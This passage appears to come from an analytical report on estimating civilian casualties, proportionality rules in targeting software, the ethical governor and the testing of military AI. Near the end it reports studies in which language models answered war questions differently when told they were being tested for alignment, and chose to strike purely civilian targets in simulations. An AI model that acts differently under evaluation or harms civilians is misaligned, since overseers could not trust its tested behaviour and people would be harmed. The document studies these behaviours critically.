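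Accounts differ on when the United States relaxed its limit of zero. Defense Daily puts the change at the end of 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported looser rules in April of that year. Israel tightened its rules from November 2023, halving the limit for low-level targets. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said its methods had consistently followed the law.

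At the start of the war, Israel had also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day. Without a daily limit, a cut-off for each strike doesn't limit the total number of expected deaths. An army could carry out 100 strikes, each expected to kill 20 civilians, or 2,000 in total, without exceeding a cut-off of 20.

A strike below the cut-off can still be unlawful. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, by authors with military experience, gives the example of a strike expected to kill two civilians. Nobody may approve the attack if those deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and even if they would not be, the rules of engagement may still require a general's approval.

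The two tests can therefore give opposite answers. Killing three civilians to destroy one rifle would probably be disproportionate, even if the cut-off were 20. Killing five to stop a bomb headed for a crowded market might be lawful even if the cut-off were zero, though the commander would need a superior's permission. The next section covers the separate task of weighing harm against advantage.

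A limit of zero forecast civilian deaths is also weaker than a requirement of near certainty that no civilian will die. An analyst may forecast zero deaths because a house is probably empty, even if there is a 10% chance that a family is inside. The limit of zero for most targets in Iraq and Syria was therefore weaker than the near-certainty standard, which did not apply there.

The Pentagon dropped numerical cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it had not found them effective or useful. Just Security notes that approval levels still depend on expected casualties. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a cut-off forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said that lower cut-offs lead to less civilian harm. This is plausible, but armies may choose low cut-offs for smaller, slower campaigns, which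 would kill fewer civilians anyway.

David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero civilian casualties prolongs a war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. If he is right, the limit protects people near the target but allows the group to harm more people later.

A superior's approval may also be a weak check. Gersten said that General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, agreed to his requests for a higher cut-off "100 times out of 100". Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case, or approval may have been a formality.

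### Where AI enters the estimate

AI can help analysts count people, infer how many are at home and predict damage. Software that recognises people in drone video could count everyone who enters or leaves a building, which is tedious for a human. But if six people enter and four leave, the count shows only that at least two are inside, because it misses anyone who stayed indoors throughout the recording.

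Palantir, an American data company, has demonstrated a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and homes. According to the company's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the tool always checks the global no-strike list, which may be out of date. It can also search phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. AI picks out signs of civilians in this material, and the user confirms or rejects them.

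Such a tool could find families sheltering in a warehouse that isn't on any list. But the customer chooses the search distance, the data and the number of checks, so a careless one could make the search too narrow to find much. A safer design would enforce minimum settings and require a written reason for rejecting any sign of civilians.

Israel's military also uses machine learning to predict how many civilians an attack might affect, according to the NZ Herald. A former senior military official said intelligence reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an AI system. A commander who does not know that a number came from a model is unlikely to ask how old the model's data are.

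Better models of damage could also improve these estimates. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit organisation, suggests using AI to account for local building materials and to predict harm to infrastructure. Airwars' *UK Inquiry into Mosul and Raqqa* (2018) found that most credibly reported civilian deaths in the battles for those cities involved damaged or destroyed buildings where people had lived, taken shelter or been held by Islamic State.

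### The traffic-light estimate in Gaza

A senior Israeli military source told the Guardian that an algorithm estimates how many civilians remain in a place and shows the result as green, yellow or red. The source called the measurement "very accurate".

According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, the Israeli army divides Gaza into 620 blocks and uses signals from phone towers to estimate how many phones are active in each. It compares this activity with pre-war levels to calculate the share of residents who remain, and officers then apply that share to individual houses. If 80% of a neighbourhood has left, a house where ten people used to live counts as holding two. Two intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them* (2025) say that green marks areas where at most 20% of residents remain.

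A senior Israeli official, however, said in JNS's *How the IDF is reducing civilian casualties in Gaza* that the control centre that runs the map serves mainly a humanitarian purpose. The map may well help an army follow an evacuation, but a rough figure for several streets is a poor guide to who is inside one house.

Counting phones is an imperfect way to count people. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), for a population of about 2.3 million. Young children rarely carry phones, and the war cut off the electricity needed to charge them. If everyone stayed in a block but 80% of the phones ran out of power, software that did not correct for this would mark the block green, as if most people had left.

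Even a correct average for a block can be badly wrong for a single house. Suppose a block has 100 houses with ten residents each, and 80 families leave while 20 stay. The average is then two people per house, but 80 houses are empty and 20 hold ten people each. If the army chooses a house because a phone shows that a militant has come home, his family is more likely than most to have stayed. The true number may therefore be close to ten, and the average would be too low by a factor of up to five.

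Some evidence points to errors on this scale. The intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Khan Younis was marked green in May 2025 although many people clearly remained. The magazine also reported that a strike on one school killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there, which would mean the estimate was too low by at least a factor of three.

This is a single case from anonymous sources, and the article included no reply from the army. Nobody has published an error rate for the system. According to Just Security, the army rarely tried to count the civilians its strikes had killed, so its officers could not check the estimates. No public evidence therefore supports the claim that the system is "very accurate".

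Just Security accepts that statistics can sometimes be more accurate than traditional intelligence. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was producing 246 a month. Spies had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But the mathematicians were estimating total production, and they could not have used the same method to work out how many tanks were in a particular garage.

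Just Security argues that Israel could not justify relying on the statistical estimate as a general practice, even though Israel might say that an estimate was better than none, especially early in the war. Israeli drones could observe almost any building in Gaza at short notice, so officers could have used the map to decide where to look, then checked the house itself.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

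A single number can also hide how much harm is possible. Suppose a house next to the bomb-maker's workshop is empty with probability 90% and holds 12 people with probability 10%, and a strike would kill everyone inside. The mean number of deaths is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.2.

A cap of 2 on the mean would allow the strike. But the agency could instead apply the cap to the 95th percentile, the smallest number for which the chance of that many deaths or fewer is at least 95%. Zero is too low because the chance of no deaths is only 90%, so the 95th percentile is 12 and the cap forbids the strike.

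A percentile can miss danger too, if the danger is unlikely enough:

| Who may be in the house | Mean deaths | 95th percentile | Cap of 2 on the mean | Cap of 2 on the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (90%) or 12 people (10%) | 1.2 | 12 | Allows | Forbids |
| One person (100%) | 1 | 1 | Allows | Allows |
| Nobody (96%) or 100 people (4%) | 4 | 0 | Forbids | Allows |

The last row might describe a warehouse that displaced families could be using as a shelter. An agency that wants to guard against both kinds of danger should require a strike to stay within both caps.

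This caution can also lead to deaths. In 100 cases like the first row, strikes would kill 120 bystanders on average, but about 90 of the strikes would harm none. If each strike would save three people from future attacks, abandoning all 100 would result in 300 more deaths from those attacks. The agency can prevent many of these deaths by finding out whether the house is empty. If another hour of watching settles the question and the target is still there, the agency can strike in about 90 cases and hold back in the other ten.

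The published American worksheet gives one casualty figure each for day, night and special events, but no ranges. Software could easily add a range to each figure and show the main source of uncertainty, such as "no view of the ground floor since Tuesday".

### The people an estimate misses

A range helps only if it includes the right possibilities, and analysts often fail to consider people they cannot see. Before the battle for Raqqa in Syria, American forces bombed a former school where they believed Islamic State was hiding weapons and fighters. Officials later saw no clear evidence of dead civilians in surveillance images and dismissed reports of casualties. Human Rights Watch visited the site, learned that families had been sheltering there and named 40 of the dead, according to *Civilian Casualties* by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND found the same pattern dozens of times.

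More infantry might have helped locate civilians by talking to residents. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND found the shortage of ground forces made it hard to learn where civilians were sheltering. But sending more soldiers into the city would have put them in greater danger.

In March 2017, an American strike on two snipers in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the commander who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. The bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, according to the American military. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would not have approved the strike if he had known how many people were present.

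The American method deliberately leaves out secondary explosions like the one in Mosul, because analysts cannot predict them consistently. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and passers-by whose presence nobody can predict. These omissions are understandable, but each makes the estimate too low. An agency could at least add an allowance for passers-by, based on counts from the same hour on earlier days.

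Old population data can make estimates too high or too low, because a census may overcount a street that people have fled and undercount the street where they now shelter. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census of Gaza, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data.

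### Deaths after the strike

Some bystanders die days or months after an attack because it cut off their electricity, water or medical care. Suppose the workshop shares a transformer with a clinic, where 40 patients depend on powered equipment. If a long power cut raises each patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, it will cause two additional deaths on average. An estimate limited to people near the explosion would miss these deaths.

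Geairon explains in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) that the law requires attackers to consider indirect harm when they can foresee it. Her example is an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without a model, a commander may know only that a blackout would be bad for hospitals. AI could estimate how long the blackout would last, which areas would lose power, and how water pumps and hospitals would be affected. Commanders would then find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

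The same model can create false confidence if its data are incomplete. Geairon notes that databases often miss improvised repairs and the informal routes people use to reach food and care. A quick repair could make the harm smaller than forecast, while the loss of an unrecorded route could make it much larger.

Estimating the harm from each strike separately can also miss damage that builds up. If a city has three pumping stations, losing one may cause a shortage, but losing all three cuts off the water. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) reports RAND's finding that the coalition in Raqqa paid close attention to the casualty risk of each strike but largely ignored the long-term effect on people's livelihoods. The battle left 60–80% of the city uninhabitable. A planning system should therefore keep a running total of lost homes, power, water and hospital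 beds, and update it before each new strike.

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) also covers links between military and civilian systems. Its model assesses the side effects of attacking an enemy's AI system, physically or electronically. It does not use AI to forecast deaths from an air strike. The model records how the enemy's system is connected to civilian services and then applies written rules. One rule flags a risk if the attack would cause collateral damage and the target's data quality scores 0.5 or less. Another calls for measures to reduce the harm if it would be severe and its probability is at least 0.75.

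Maathuis and Cools demonstrate the model on one invented case, a cyberattack on military software that shares computing resources with civilian emergency services. They give the data a quality score of 0.45 and the harm a probability of 0.81, so both rules apply. The model recommends a measure such as delaying the attack until the civilian systems can be disconnected. The example shows that the rules work as written, but the model has not been tested on real attacks or casualty records, or with military users.

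An inspector could trace exactly which values led to a recommendation, which is an advantage. But someone still has to supply the probability, and the 0.75 threshold is far too high for rare disasters. For example, a 10% chance of killing 12 people would not trigger the second rule.

### Comparing forecasts with deaths

The best test of an estimate is to compare it with what happened, but armed forces have published very little of the data needed to do this. In 2021 the Pentagon told Defense Daily that its process was rigorous and that measuring how well a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties was generally not practical. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying that such statistics were practical and necessary because researchers had observed differences between predicted and actual harm.

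Garlasco said the military never compared expected deaths with actual deaths, partly because investigators in Afghanistan stopped visiting strike sites in 2015. He said the forecasts could be too high as well as too low. Defense Daily also reported that correcting forecasts that were too high would give commanders more freedom to act without putting more civilians in danger.

The strikes in Mosul, Raqqa and Gaza prove that large underestimates happen, but they don't show how often. They became known because many people died, and nobody investigates most strikes that go as planned. A fair comparison of forecasts with actual harm would need a random sample of strikes, including those forecast to harm no bystanders, and investigators who can speak to survivors. A later section explains how to record casualties.

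If such a sample found 60 deaths where the forecasts added up to 20, the agency could multiply its future estimates by three. This would raise the mean for the house beside the workshop from 1.2 to 3.6, above the cap. But multiplying would not correct forecasts of zero. If most of the deaths occurred in buildings that analysts had recorded as empty, the agency would have to change how it decides that a building is empty.

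## Putting proportionality into the system's instructions

Once analysts have forecast how many bystanders a strike may kill, someone has to decide whether that number is excessive for what the strike would achieve. Software that ranks possible strikes needs a rule for comparing success with harm, even if its developers never thought of it as a proportionality rule. They can write it as a weighted sum, a fixed cap on harm, a strict order of priorities or a limit on the probability of serious harm, and each form leads to a different kind of mistake.

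### One decision under four rules

Suppose the agency has identified the bomb-maker with the certainty it requires, and nobody can arrest him. Planners could strike his building at night (A), strike his workshop in the early evening (B), or wait for him to drive alone on an empty road, which he may never do (C).

| Option | Chance of success | Expected bystander deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 |
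| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.05 |

They could also do nothing, which would kill no bystanders but have no chance of success.

A weighted sum gives each option a score:

score = *pV* − *wD*.

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of success, *D* the expected number of bystander deaths and *w* the weight on each death. If *V* is 10, the choice depends on the weight:

| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected |
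|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.75 | 4.975 | A |
| 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.95 | B |
| 5 | −11 | 4.5 | 4.75 | C |

Dividing the value by the weight gives the number of bystander deaths that would cancel out the benefit of killing the bomb-maker. It is 20 in the first row, 10 in the second and 2 in the third. Doing nothing would score highest only if the weight were above 100.

If the weight stays at 1 and the value rises from 10 to 20, the scores become 14, 13.5 and 9.95. The choice moves from B back to A, and the expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 4. Doubling the value has the same effect on the choice as halving the weight. An agency could settle the weight after months of debate, and an officer could still undo the result by rating the target twice as important.

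The other three forms do not need a value for the target, but they depend just as heavily on their settings:

| Form | Setting that selects A | Setting that selects B | Setting that selects C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under a cap on expected deaths, then maximise success | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reach a minimum chance of success, then minimise deaths | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Limit the chance of serious harm, then maximise success | 2% chance of 5 or more deaths | 10% chance of 4 or more deaths | 2% chance of 4 or more deaths |

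A cap is easy to inspect, and nobody can get around it by exaggerating a target's importance. But the software gives no weight to deaths within the cap. With a cap of 5, it would choose A over B even if A raised the chance of success by only one percentage point. The same cap would apply to the bomb-maker and to a minor courier, unless the agency set a separate one for each kind of target.

In a strict order, the software considers the second aim only when options are equal on the first. If success came first, the software would choose A, and deaths would matter only in a tie. If avoiding deaths came first, it would always do nothing, because even C carries a small risk. The version in the table avoids both extremes by setting a minimum chance of success, but raising that minimum from 70% to 71% would switch the choice from B to A. A strict order works much better for absolute rules. Even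 certain success can't justify deliberately attacking a civilian, so the software should apply that ban before comparing options.

Applying a limit on the probability of serious harm requires more information than the average number of deaths. The last row of the table assumes that A would kill exactly four people, that B has a 5% chance of killing ten, and that C has a 0.5% chance of killing ten. If "serious" means five or more deaths, a 2% limit rules out B but allows A, which would kill eight times as many people on average as B. If it means four or more, the same limit allows only C. Like the cap on the 95th percentile, this limit needs to be combined with a cap on average deaths.

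### Older attempts to write such rules

Maximising one thing while keeping others within limits is called constrained optimisation. George Dantzig developed one of its most widely used methods in 1947 while working on planning problems for the US Air Force. Airlines and oil refineries still use methods derived from it. In the 1950s Abraham Charnes and William Cooper added limits on probability, for problems such as planning heating-oil production without knowing how cold the winter will be.

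An especially useful idea from this field is the shadow price, which is how much the result would improve if a limit were slightly looser. In the example, raising the cap from 0.5 to 4 expected deaths would add 20 percentage points to the chance of success. That is 3.5 more expected deaths for 0.2 of a success, or 17.5 deaths for each additional success. This is hard to see from A alone, because 4 expected deaths for a 0.9 chance of success is only about 4.4 deaths per success. A planning tool should therefore show how much each increase in expected harm would raise the chance of success.

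Another line of research began with household robots. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box, because its instructions mention only the box. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers tried penalising side effects in general. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalised actions that made it harder to return to earlier situations. Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised actions that changed a robot's ability to achieve a range of other goals. These methods reduced side effects in mostly simple simulated worlds.

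A general penalty has two weaknesses as a model for targeting. It is another weight whose size someone has to choose, and it needs a baseline, meaning a description of what would have happened without the action. An army that counted only deaths above that baseline could discount the killing of hospital patients who were already gravely ill. For a targeting system, it is safer to name the harm directly and count every bystander.

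### The ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build the law of war into a weapon is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech designed in the late 2000s. The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine running too fast. Arkin's governor was a program that stood between the software proposing an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It allowed an attack only if all of these conditions held:

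- The robot had identified the target with enough certainty.
- The attack broke no prohibition in the law of war or the mission's rules.
- The mission's rules required an attack on such a target.
- The expected collateral damage was acceptable for a target of that importance.

For the last condition, the team rated each target's military necessity from 1 to 5. The governor allowed no collateral damage at 1 and even high collateral damage at 5. These settings were hypothetical, but they have the same weakness as the weighted sum. An officer could remove the limit on collateral damage by changing a target's rating from 2 to 5, though the separate prohibitions would still apply.

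The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor's rules absolutely prohibited harming the hospital, but let it calculate whether the risk to the people in the taxi was acceptable. It found a way to attack that spared both buildings but might kill those people.

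The governor's published procedure starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the least harmful way to use it. If the remaining damage is acceptable, the search ends there. With weapons A, B and C and a limit of 5 deaths, it would stop at A without examining B. The design also assumes that a robot can tell fighters from civilians accurately, which is the hardest part of the problem.

According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, the US Army gave Arkin $300,000 over three years, less than any of his earlier defence grants. He did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the result. "You just finish the project, hand it in," he said, adding that there is little or no feedback. He later told Robohub that his group had developed a version for health care.

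The system made it easier to spare someone than to kill them, and that feature is worth keeping. Any operator could stop the robot's attack, but overriding its refusal to fire took two people, and the system would then send a message to military lawyers.

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, calls the idea of an ethical governor misleading and dangerous. He argues that the comparison with a steam engine's governor leaves out a conflict of interest. An engine's owner wants the governor to work because a failure could wreck the engine, whereas an army wants to win and may find that the ethical governor gets in the way. This is a strong criticism of a governor that an army alone sets and inspects, though giving an outside inspector access to the settings would partly address it.

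A more recent model shows how a single score can mislead. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated an officer and an AI system jointly assessing a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The attack could also cut off hospital equipment from its data links. The model's proportionality score was positive for only 44% of the hour of planning, so the attack failed the test.

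Caution was probably the right result, but the score fell for a strange reason. In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI system has. When trust in it collapsed, the system lost authority and the calculated advantage turned negative, even though the air defences were no less important than before. A commander who saw only the score would not know that distrust in the software had lowered it.

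### The case against numbers

In 2026 the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey objected to treating proportionality as a calculation at all. In her view, whether harm is "excessive" is a qualitative judgement for a reasonable commander who knows the circumstances and acts in good faith. The ICRC's commentary on the Additional Protocols likewise leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement". Civilian harm also includes mental injury, displacement and the loss of livelihoods or cultural sites, and there is no common unit for adding these to deaths.

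Dorsey also thinks that focusing on proportionality puts the law's steps in the wrong order. Precautions come first, and proportionality matters only if some harm remains after them, as a last safeguard against an attack that should not go ahead. A scoring formula merges the two steps. In the example, waiting for the bomb-maker to leave is a precaution, but the formula treats it as one more option and discards it whenever another scores higher. A commander might still have a lawful reason for rejecting C, such as an attack planned for the next morning, but would have to give that reason.

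Her third concern is that people will rely on numbers instead of reasoning. During the Vietnam War, American officials measured their control of the countryside with a computerised scoring system for villages. The results looked precise but were inaccurate, because some scores were subjective and others were manipulated. Dorsey fears that militaries using AI will repeat this mistake much faster. Commanders may trust the system too readily (automation bias), fix on the first casualty estimate they see, or lose the skill of making such judgements themselves. If they routinely approve strikes just under a casualty cut-off, that level of harm may come to seem normal and the next cut-off may be higher.

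Dorsey accepts that software can inform a commander. She wants planning systems to include deliberate pauses, and she wants training to compare new cases with past ones instead of teaching numerical thresholds. Her claim that software will always lack the flexibility for such judgements is the weakest part of her argument, since AI systems are improving quickly. Her points about the order of the steps and the influence of numbers would apply even to a very capable system.

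### Why unstated weights still matter

A commander who refuses to put a number on a bystander's life still has to choose an option, and that choice implies a weight on bystander deaths. Choosing A over B means accepting 3.5 more expected deaths for a 20-percentage-point higher chance of success. If success has a value of 10, choosing A implies a weight below about 0.57, choosing B implies one between about 0.57 and 4.4, and choosing C implies a higher one. The people near the target face the same danger whether or not the commander set that weight deliberately.

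Inspectors can't check a weight that nobody has written down. One commander might accept ten times as many deaths as another for the same kind of target, and each could truthfully report having weighed everything carefully. If the weights were written down, an inspector could compare them, ask why they differ and notice if they change after a bad week. Dorsey could reply that the facts differ from case to case, so a single choice doesn't prove that a commander has a fixed weight. That is true, but a pattern over hundreds of strikes would be hard to explain this way.

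Language models also give unstated weights to different considerations. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, how willing they would be to start a war. Each scenario described five factors as either high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Chupilkin ran all 32 combinations ten times and calculated how strongly each factor affected a model's answers. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect in the other three.

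Chupilkin then added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the instructions. Average willingness to start the war fell from about 21 to 7 on a scale of 100, and civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 models. The main change was that success and domestic support carried less weight in the models' answers, with no clear increase in the weight given to civilian victims.

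The experiment shows that a model can weigh civilian deaths in a way that nobody wrote down, and that one sentence can change that weighting. It doesn't show how many deaths a model would accept in a strike, because it concerned whole wars and used only the words "high" and "low". An agency that leaves the formula out of its software but asks such a model to recommend a strike still relies on a numerical weighting of civilian deaths, without knowing what it is.

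### How far experts disagree

If experts agreed on how many deaths are excessive, engineers could copy their answer. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested whether they do. The figures here come from an earlier Hebrew report on the experiment, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019).

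The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small air base. In both scenarios, the attacker had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. The experiment therefore isolated the judgement that, according to Dorsey, remains after an attacker has taken all precautions.

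Participants who considered the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, permissible almost regardless of how many it killed, or permissible up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to name. They could also say they had no reasoned answer. The researchers presented the attacks to some people as past events and to others as future ones, and varied the order of the attacks. They also told some participants that the attack would kill 30 civilians, to see whether an arbitrary number would influence the answers.

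The table shows the median number of acceptable deaths among people who named one, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets:

| Target | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Air base | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

These ranges leave out the most extreme answers. A few officers gave numbers for the headquarters so large that the mean was 11,448, although the median was 50. Even within the middle half, one academic could accept ten times as many deaths as another. In the bomb-maker example, raising the weight tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, moved the choice from A to C.

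The experts did understand the principle. They were less likely than the public to choose an extreme answer, and they tended to allow more deaths for the more important target. Neither the academics' field nor the officers' combat experience explained the disagreement. Nationality explained some of it, since Americans named higher numbers than other participants and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues conclude that experts agree only on extreme cases, where the harm is tiny or huge compared with the military value.

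The test with the number 30 gives mixed support to Dorsey's worry about numbers. The number influenced the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect on the officers. That is encouraging for commanders who see a forecast on a screen, though an officer answering a questionnaire is under much less pressure than one approving a strike.

Many participants didn't name a number, so the results come from fewer people than the full sample. For the headquarters, 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 members of the public named one. The descriptions of the two invented targets also leave out much of what a commander would know. Blank, Corn and Jensen made a similar complaint about a different survey in an exchange at Just Security. Participants may therefore have disagreed partly about how useful it would be to destroy the headquarters, and better intelligence could reduce that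 part of the disagreement.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but there are related studies. In an earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings of suspected terrorists, and their answers also varied with the relevant facts. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes a 2026 survey in which Americans preferred strikes with fewer civilian casualties even when the chance of success was lower. That suggests some public support for choosing B or C over A.

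Polling the public would not settle the weight, however, because the result would depend on whom the pollsters asked. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) reports a gap between left and right that persisted even at the start of the Israel–Hamas war. Telling people what others on their side thought did not change their answers.

### What the disagreement means for the rule

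Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute in *Study Reveals: Proportionality in War Still a Riddle* that converting military value into permitted deaths would require a coefficient, and that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". Averaging the experts' answers would produce a number with no special authority. For the headquarters, that number would depend on whether the engineers used the officers' median of 50 or their mean of 11,448.

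The researchers want to keep the rule, which still forbids the extreme cases. They suggest that a state might refrain from attacking when in doubt if its existence is not threatened, as is true in most counter-terrorism. They accept that restraint can also cause moral harm.

In a reply printed with the 2019 report, the legal scholar Amichai Cohen says he thinks the proportionality rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He writes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. An agency can verify all of these steps without agreeing on a number. But an army could follow every step and still kill 50 people to reach a minor target, so it must also judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

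Mordechai Kremnitzer, another legal scholar who replied to the report, would make the judgement itself clearer. He suggests asking how many of our own civilians we would accept as casualties if the enemy had a similar military advantage to gain, and expressing that advantage in lives saved wherever possible. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* warns that a test of this kind, which treats every civilian alike, is useful but not enough and can sometimes mislead. For example, it could expose a double standard, but two commanders with equal concern for all civilians might still disagree about how many deaths are excessive.

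*In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by three of the experiment's authors, proposes looking at the rule through virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character and motives it expresses. This approach may help in training commanders, but it offers nothing an engineer could implement in software.

### Dividing the decision

The disagreement concerns how much harm is excessive, and much of the rest of the decision does not depend on resolving it. An agency can fix those parts in advance:

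| Part of the decision | Fixed in advance | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful target | Bans on attacking civilians and protected sites; minimum certainty about identity | Judging whether new facts create doubt |
| Alternatives | Every plan includes waiting and doing nothing | Proposing others and judging which are feasible |
| Expected harm | Caps on average deaths and on the chance of serious harm | Noticing what the forecast has missed |
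| Military advantage | Required evidence and a written explanation | Judging what this strike would achieve |
| Excessive harm | Nothing beyond the caps | Deciding whether the remaining harm is excessive |

The bans should be separate from any scoring. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counted how often three language models chose to strike purely civilian targets in 14-turn military simulations. The averages were about 3.5 strikes per simulation for LLaMA-3.1, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Gemini-2.5. Newer models have replaced these, but a ban enforced by separate software would protect civilians whichever model proposes the strike.

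Software can also reject some options without assigning a value to a life. It can rule out any option if another is at least as likely to succeed and would kill fewer bystanders. This check would have prevented the governor from choosing the first acceptable weapon when a less harmful one was equally effective.

Someone other than the officer proposing the strike should assess the military advantage and write down the assessment before seeing the casualty forecast. Otherwise, anyone who wants the strike can respond to a high forecast by raising the value, as in the move from 10 to 20. If new intelligence changes the assessment, the record should keep both assessments.

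The caps should be secret from the enemy but open to inspectors. A group that knew the cap was one expected death could keep enough civilians near its leaders to exceed it. Staying below a cap must never count as permission to strike, and the commander should be able to refuse any strike.

With a cap of one expected death, the software would remove A from the list. It would then show the commander B and C, without a total score or a recommendation, and state that B adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success and 0.45 expected deaths compared with C. The commander might choose C if the bomb-maker has no attack planned, or B if the bomb-maker is about to deliver a bomb, and would refer to that fact in the written reason.

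Inspectors could later calculate the weights that a commander's choices imply and compare them with those of other commanders. This would allow them to audit the weights without letting a formula make the decision. Limiting the total harm from many strikes would need a separate check.

With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes this judgement at the moment of attack, so the commander has to make it before launch, for every situation the weapon might meet while it is active. That is realistic in a small stretch of open sea that observers have just searched for other boats, but not in the bomb-maker's street, where a family may come home at any time.

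## Testing the system before it is used

Minimum certainties and caps on harm protect people only if the estimates they rely on are right. If the software wrongly gives the taxi driver a 96% probability of being a target, a 95% minimum will not protect him. Testers have to find out how often such mistakes happen before anyone acts on the software's output.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised it would undergo "rigorous testing". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examine how to keep such a promise. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they divide the proof into a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in use. They consider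 the argument the weakest part. An agency may test its software thoroughly on phone records from one war and still have no good reason to expect the same results in the next.

### What a test has to show

Testers have to measure error rates on people like those the system will judge. If the innocent people in the test are office workers from another country, a low false positive rate is weak evidence of how rarely the system will wrongly flag taxi drivers and journalists in the bomb-maker's city. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars, which engineers evaluate for particular roads and weather. Those conditions are part of any claim about the car, and extending the claim to other conditions takes more evidence. A claim about targeting software should therefore name the place, the group, the kind of data and the period.

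The system's probabilities also have to be calibrated, which a small test cannot establish. If it rates 20 people 95% likely to be targets and one turns out to be innocent, the result matches the 95% rating exactly, but a system that was right only 85% of the time would make one mistake or none in about 18% of such tests.

Testers should also change the conditions, for instance by removing half of the phone data, and check whether the software's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

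Finally, they have to test the software together with the people who use it. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 names, 100 of them belonging to innocent people, and the analysts who review the names never reject a real target. With an hour for each name, the analysts reject 80 of the innocent people, which leaves 20 among 920 names. With three minutes for each name, they reject only 20, which leaves 80 among 980. A test of the software alone would give a precision of 90% in both cases, although innocent people make up about 2% of the final list in the first case and 8% in the second.

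Test results for one kind of system may not apply to another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) shows that tools for processing intelligence, nominating targets and guiding weapons work differently and have different problems. A targeting support system may combine a translation tool, a face matcher and a model that ranks suspects. Each could pass its own test even though the ranking model relies on mistranslations, so the agency also has to test them together.

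### Legal review under Article 36

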